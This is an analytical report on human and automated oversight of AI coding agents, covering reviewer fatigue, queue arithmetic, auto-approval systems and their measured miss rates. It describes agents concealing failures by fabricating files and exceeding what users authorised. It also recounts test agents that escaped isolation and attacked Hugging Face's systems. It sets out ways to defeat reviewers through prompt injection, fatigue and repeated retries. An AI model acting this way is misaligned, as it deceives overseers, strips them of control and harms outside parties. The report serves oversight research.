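Fatigue and inattention can develop within an hour, but the lack of practice behind Bainbridge's irony of automation erodes operators' skill over months or years. Operators also lose their feel for how the system normally behaves. The unusual situations in which they must still intervene demand more skill than routine ones. Improving the automation makes this worse because it leaves them even less practice.

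Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good reviewer needs domain knowledge, scepticism and an up-to-date understanding of the work. People maintain these by doing the work, looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, which are the tasks an agent takes over. New programmers may never acquire the skills. Experienced ones start to use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were designed to get past reviewers who use the second shortcut.

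Bainbridge's argument has two parts, and the evidence is better for the first, that catching errors takes skill. In the silent-defect study, self-described beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, but the pattern fits the argument.

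The second part is that using agents erodes the skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and research on several kinds of AI use, including an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said their own coding skills were getting rusty. This evidence makes the erosion plausible, but the essay experiment didn't measure whether overseers catch a smaller share of errors after a year on the job.

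If skill does erode, overseers will need regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with training on what errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. Employers would have to pay people to do work that an agent could do faster, but airlines accept a similar cost when they send pilots to simulators.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as the work goes on. Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on the objection, because they show many users adapting by reviewing less. The share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

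Poor approvals may also affect the agent if developers use them in training, through the feedback loop described earlier. If a developer had used each tester's decision in Anthropic's experiment as a training label, 910 of the 1,053 labels would have marked a dangerous command as acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice and choose plans or explanations that hide problems. They cite work in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources, though it doesn't show that the agents learned to do so from careless approvals. Developers who train on approvals should first check them against an independent measure of whether the action was right.

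### When the advice is discriminatory

Discriminatory advice may be harder to recognise than a dangerous command, which looks wrong to anyone who understands it. Each discriminatory recommendation concerns one applicant and comes with plausible reasons, so it may look ordinary. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would resist such advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

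The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, with fair advice, generic advice or none, and was paid according to the actual performance of one of the chosen applicants. Those with an AI saw how it weighted each characteristic, and the researchers warned users of the generic models that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

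The professionals followed advice from the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, their choices were biased against women. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the professionals overruled the AI no more often when it was discriminatory than when it was fair. A bank that counted how often its officers overruled the system would conclude that they were supervising it closely, even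 though the AI's bias still affected the overall results.

The payment scheme may have contributed, because it rewarded choosing good performers but not fairness. Many employers create similar incentives, however. In follow-up interviews and workshops, the 13 participants who discussed how they decide at work tended to put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people also followed biased advice in a University of Washington experiment with simulated AI recommendations.

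The professionals asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends both, along with training and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The study did not test these remedies. Monitoring outcomes seems the most promising, because discrimination is visible in the totals.

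### Whether a person improves on the AI

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make the overall result worse by overruling the AI when it was right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the setup resembled human review.

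Each comparison is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 41st percentile of results from the better of the two working alone.

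The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that found both effects with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

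That explanation fits some reported successes of human oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers, mentions child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Such experts may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks.

The catch rate also depends on whether the person can approve commands the AI has blocked, as well as block commands it has approved. In Anthropic's experiment, giving the testers the final say on every command would have reduced the catch rate from 89.0% to 13.6%. Letting either reviewer block a command would have raised it slightly, to 89.6%. A weak human reviewer does little damage to safety if they can block actions but can't overrule the AI's blocks, although each extra reviewer may also block more harmless actions.

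Most of the studies in the 2024 analysis predate today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023. This may be because people were getting better at working with AI, or because newer systems suited them better.

Later evidence makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experimenters had tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers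 checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. The results also varied widely, and an average across such different tasks can't predict how a particular bank or software team will do.

Average performance is also an imperfect test of an overseer. A person who slightly lowers accuracy on routine cases may be worth having if they stop one disastrous action a year, and these experiments were not designed to detect that. The law may require a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But the results are evidence against assuming that human review always improves the outcome.

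Explanations are a popular way to help reviewers, but the evidence on them is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the studies behind the 2024 results, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they didn't. Without feedback, a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may persuade people to accept it.

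Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Feedback doesn't always work. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. The programmers' feedback was at least concrete, because it concerned code they had just approved.

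Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help more than asking the person to check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This correlation across experiments may reflect other differences among them, but it fits the finding that people help most where they judge better than the AI. At the bank in the earlier example, the software could calculate the credit score while the loan officer phoned the applicant to ask about a missed payment. The officer would have information the system lacked and a better reason to disagree with it.

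## When systems act faster than people can review

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents work faster than a person can properly review, so even a careful, rested reviewer can fall behind. How far behind depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes to judge.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose requests reach a single reviewer at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can handle μ an hour. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, and the reviewer handles them in order. The average time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision is then 1/(μ − λ) hours. A reviewer who takes an average of 30 seconds per request has a μ of 120.

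| Requests an hour (λ) | Average wait | Average number of undecided requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | 1 |
| 90 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| 108 | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 114 | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 118 | 30 minutes | 59 |

The wait grows much faster than the workload. The reviewer gets 80% more requests at 108 an hour than at 60, but each request waits five times as long. Random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to catch up. Once λ reaches μ, the backlog grows without limit. At 150 requests an hour it grows by about 30 an hour, leaving about 240 requests waiting after an eight-hour day. A short surge can also create a backlog, as when requests from Waymo's cars piled up during the San Francisco power cut.

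An agent waiting for approval often can't send another request until it gets an answer, so the backlog levels off and the agents lose time instead. If 20 agents would each make 10 requests an hour, but their one reviewer can answer only 120 of the 200, each agent runs at about 60% of its normal speed and the reviewer never gets a pause.

Thirty seconds is also optimistic for anything complicated. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment averaged 10.8 minutes per task when they found and fixed a silent defect. At that pace, μ is less than 6 per hour.

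Anthropic reported 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform in September 2026. If they all worked at once and each made 10 requests an hour, they would make 300,000 requests an hour. The rate of 10 an hour is an assumption, but a modest one for agents that can take hundreds of steps in a session. At 30 seconds per request, 2,500 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Covering every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours would take 10,500 staff, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

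Sharing a queue shortens the wait. Two reviewers who each get 108 requests an hour take five minutes on average to answer one, but if they share a single queue of 216 requests an hour, the average falls to about 2.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Sharing doesn't add capacity, so the company would still need at least 2,500 people however it organised them.

### Four ways out

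A company that can't employ thousands of reviewers can slow its agents down, review a sample of their actions, read each request less carefully, or hand the review to a machine.

If a company slows its agents, people can still review every action, but the work takes longer. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. Even if an agent wrote the change instantly, the review would still take an hour, so the work could go at most five times as fast. A company that bought agents for their speed will be reluctant to accept that limit, and a self-driving car in traffic can't wait for review at all. Slowing down makes the most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

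Sampling limits what a reviewer can catch. If a reviewer checks a random share f of the actions and catches a share c of the harmful ones in the sample, the overall catch rate is f × c. A reviewer who checks one action in 20 and catches 60% of the harmful ones in that sample catches 3% of all harmful actions, while a perfect reviewer checking the same share would catch 5%.

If a reviewer has a 3% chance of catching each mistake, review is almost useless against a single disastrous action, but it can work well against a fault that keeps recurring. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake 100 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A bank could discover this way that its system misreads payslips, and then correct it. The calculation assumes that each chance is independent, which isn't true if the reviewer doesn't recognise the mistake however often they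 see it.

Developers can improve on random sampling by sending the riskiest actions to the reviewer. In the formula, f then becomes the share of harmful actions that the reviewer sees, which may be much larger than the share of all actions the reviewer sees. The better the software detects harm, the larger f will be.

Reading faster raises μ and lowers c. At five seconds a request, 417 people could keep up with the 30,000 agents. This may even stop more harm than careful sampling. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each and catches 60% of the harmful ones stops 0.72 an hour. A reviewer who spends five seconds and catches only 15% stops 1.08 an hour, because six times as many requests cross the screen. (Both catch rates are invented.)

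A reviewer who skims catches mostly obvious errors and leaves a misleading record. Every action in the log has a human approval, so a manager or regulator who reads it may believe that a person considered each one. If the company instead openly reviews only a sample, everyone knows that nobody checked the rest.

An automated reviewer can keep up with far more requests, and in Anthropic's experiment it did much better than the testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But a company that uses one depends on a second AI system, which someone has to check. Review by people may also just move to a later stage. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted its automated reviewer, users produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into the main code. People who choose the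 automated reviewer may be more productive anyway, but agents plausibly write more code when they stop less often, which leaves more code for people to review.

Automated comments also take time to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% of developers checked whether an AI's comments on a pull request were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. Its interviews suggest that people turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, so the correlation between AI review and overload doesn't mean that AI review causes the overload.

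### When more review makes a system less safe

Approval fatigue complicates the arithmetic, because c falls as the reviewer's workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 dangerous, meaning that a person should approve them or the system should block them. A program called a guard scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, let actions below a chosen threshold run, and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer.

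The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

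Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the guard should escalate. The dangerous actions that got through include those the guard allowed and those the reviewer missed.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
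| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every request was worse than escalating about two thirds of them, whatever the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent the reviewer 80 requests instead of 125. The guard let some dangerous actions run, but the reviewer caught enough additional ones to make up for them.

Even with reviewer fatigue, escalating less helps only if the guard can tell which actions are probably safe. In the model, an exhausted reviewer still has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action, so if the guard picked actions at random, escalating more of them would always catch more dangerous actions on average. Turan's guard could distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones to some extent, but not well. To avoid letting any dangerous action run, it had to escalate almost every safe one too.

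In the same model, an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, and by about 250 it succeeded as often as it could under the stricter guard. These results assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action, which a more permissive guard is less likely to do.

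Turan acknowledges that these results are about a model. Nobody fitted the formula to real people, and all the results come from the same 125 actions, which one person labelled. Others might have labelled them differently. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. AI personas are a weak substitute for human raters, but people would plausibly disagree too, for example about installing an unfamiliar software package.

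The least plausible assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan's exact percentages are therefore not useful for setting a threshold. But Turan seems right that a developer who adds approval prompts should account for the attention they take away from other prompts.

### A company that doubled its output

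Software companies already face this problem because AI agents write code faster than people can review it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

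Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

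Reviewers worked at least as carefully as before. The share of pull requests with commented reviews fell from 39% to 21%, but their number rose to about 1.7 times the old figure because there were so many more pull requests. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while the amount of code grew much faster.

The company's usual quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

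The steady merge rate is poor evidence of quality, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high one. Reverts are better evidence, since careless review should let through more code that people later have to remove. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to the right change. Reverts also won't reveal code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years. The changes that the company labeled as AI-written may also have been safer ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

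Flat revert rates don't prove that the automated reviewers were an adequate replacement either. Human review may have stopped few faults to begin with, in which case losing about a quarter of it would make little difference. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the programmers in the silent-defect experiment fixed only 39% of the defects.

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite, that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. One explanation it offers is that the agents' changes were smaller and more focused. At the company, AI-written changes were larger than the others, which may account for some of the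 difference.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may not see the same growth in output. The loss of human review seems more widespread, but it is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

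He and his colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as they plan output, decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. These steps don't give reviewers more time, but they would at least mean that someone had decided to leave that code unread.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Users of coding agents also respond to the volume by giving up step-by-step approval. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's typical stretch of work without human input lasted about 45 seconds, and this stayed fairly stable. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in 1,000 exceeds, rose from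 under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to intervening when something goes wrong (being "on the loop").

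That interpretation is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't mean that experienced users catch more. New users can refuse a bad command at the approval gate instead of interrupting, so some of the increase may replace refusals. People also interrupt for many reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like other everyday records, the analysis can't provide a catch rate.

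Human oversight was also less common in complex tasks. Among developers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, 87% of the actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks carry more risk, one would want more oversight of them, but they also involve more steps, so approving every step would take longer.

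Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This means the user doesn't have to watch for the right moment to interrupt. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require manual approval of every action, because such a requirement adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells these agents and benefits if people use them with fewer interruptions. The queue arithmetic still supports its argument, at least for agents that make many requests.

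### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

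According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says its own first alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents' first message. The next day, it found evidence linking its agents to the attack.

At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages would take one person about 583 hours to read. Reading them all within the five days would have required about five people at any given time, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily have provided. But the dates OpenAI gave don't indicate that anyone there was reading the messages as the agents sent them. The 1,200 agents were also a small part of a test that launched tens of thousands of agents. Extra reviewers would have helped only if OpenAI had known that the messages existed.

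The volume was again a problem when outsiders tried to work out what had happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

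## Automated reviewers and limits that act without a person

An automated reviewer can check actions as fast as an agent takes them, so its value depends mainly on how often it is wrong and what happens after it blocks something. Anthropic has published the most detail, describing the reviewer that takes over approvals in Claude Code's auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed order, starting with rules, so many actions never reach the automated reviewer. Tools that can only read or search files run at once, as does any action the user has allowed with a standing rule. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these standing rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. Rules that forbid an action still block it.

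Edits to files inside the project run without review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to a few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the automated reviewer instead.

Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project also go to the reviewer, which works in two stages. In the first, a fast filter, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Actions that pass the filter run. When the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds little overhead.

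In the earlier example, the command to delete remote branches would go to the reviewer because it runs through the shell. Anthropic says auto mode would block it. The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up old branches" does not mention the shared server.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might sway the reviewer. An agent about to delete something can usually produce a plausible reason, for example that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions there (prompt injection) that could mislead the reviewer. A separate check scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

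In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, the reviewer did worse on a set of real mistakes when it was also given the explanations and tool results. When it was given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

Removing so much context leaves the reviewer unable to check some actions. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some facts, but Claude Code collects them itself instead of relying on the agent's account. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

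Users can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will treat it as grounds for blocking. The boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, so a written rule is safer.

The agent can continue its task after a block. It receives a message that the action was refused, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the total.

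These thresholds let an agent make many attempts. If it kept trying different dangerous actions and each had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed before the twentieth block about 98% of the time. Real attempts would resemble one another, so a reviewer that blocked the first would probably block many of the rest, and most agents change course after a refusal. Still, the limit on total blocks mostly protects against an agent that is stuck, and less against one that is looking for a dangerous action the reviewer will allow.

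Some Claude Code sessions run with no person available to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached either threshold. By September, Anthropic's documentation described a weaker rule, under which Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This avoids wasting a night's work over a few false alarms, but it also removes the automatic stop from sessions that no person can step in to stop.

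### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, based on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

The true share of dangerous actions is unknown. If it were one in 1,000, then 100 of 100,000 actions would be dangerous and 99,900 harmless. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to these actions, for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together.

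| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 8,500 | about 400 |

With both stages, about five in every six blocks would stop a harmless action. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. The fast filter alone would stop ten more dangerous actions, but it would also produce about 8,100 more false blocks, which might well lead users to turn the reviewer off.

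The two rates come from different datasets, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. The false-block rate comes from ordinary work, while the miss rate comes from selected cases in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. That selection leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

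In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Users know best what they meant to authorise, so an attentive user should be good at catching this kind of mistake.

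Later figures are better, though they measure different things. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in the comparison with professional testers described earlier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in normal use.

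Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection using 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer added.

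The software developer Willison (2026) said he would like more independent confirmation of the result. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives some reason for caution. It describes the researcher Rehberger's attacks on auto mode, which succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs.

### Independent tests

The first independent evaluation found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for work on servers and software infrastructure. In each request, the user's goal was clear but the target, scale or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

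Part of the gap came from the order of the checks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the reviewer. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

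Ji and colleagues deliberately chose unclear requests, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The test dates from April, before Anthropic made improvements. Still, it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their instructions, and people do type requests as unclear as "Clean up old branches."

The reviewer also judges a command mainly by its text, which may not show what the command will do, as with the set-up script mentioned earlier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that had identical requests and commands. In one task of each pair, the tool that the command ran would secretly delete or overwrite a protected file. A reviewer that can't inspect the tool has to treat both tasks the same. When a model judged each task from the conversation alone, it reduced the harm considerably but also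 blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

Their alternative, called Caper, runs each command first in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. When Wu and colleagues used Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's own reviewer, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden dangers and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set of 682 tasks. In this arrangement, Caper blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins.

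The agent and the reviewing model in these tests came from other developers, so the 62.7% and 14.8% are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so the network has to be off. Malicious code could also appear harmless during the trial run and do its damage later. For ordinary mistakes, though, judging a command by what it did seems clearly better than guessing from its text. YoloFS, described earlier, gives people a similar advantage.

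### The spread of automated review

Auto mode began as a trial for teams, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised using it in isolated environments. It became the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and teams on 14 August 2026, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individuals and teams in most Claude apps the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

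Anthropic says that users should still personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), which is sensible given the error rates. But users have to notice that a task is high-stakes and switch modes beforehand, whereas under the old default Claude Code would have asked for approval anyway.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. The main difference is that the reviewer considers only requests to go outside Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.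 A person would therefore have faced 3 requests instead of 720.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily errors, since people approve many things without reading them. In artificial tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI wrote these test cases because its real traffic contained few dangerous ones, and they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 52 real cases.

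OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes both the messages and the tool results. OpenAI's reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it is also more exposed to persuasion and planted instructions. Trajectory Labs found that 5.83% of its attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. The rate with Auto-review was still higher than Claude Code's. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

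Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The second threshold stops an agent that mixes refused requests with harmless ones, and it adapts to long sessions better than a fixed total. After a refusal, a user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

### Limits that need no judgement at the time

A reviewer, human or automated, has to recognise a dangerous action to stop it, but a fixed limit works even if nobody does. Someone sets the limit in advance and ordinary software enforces it, so no explanation from the agent can override it.

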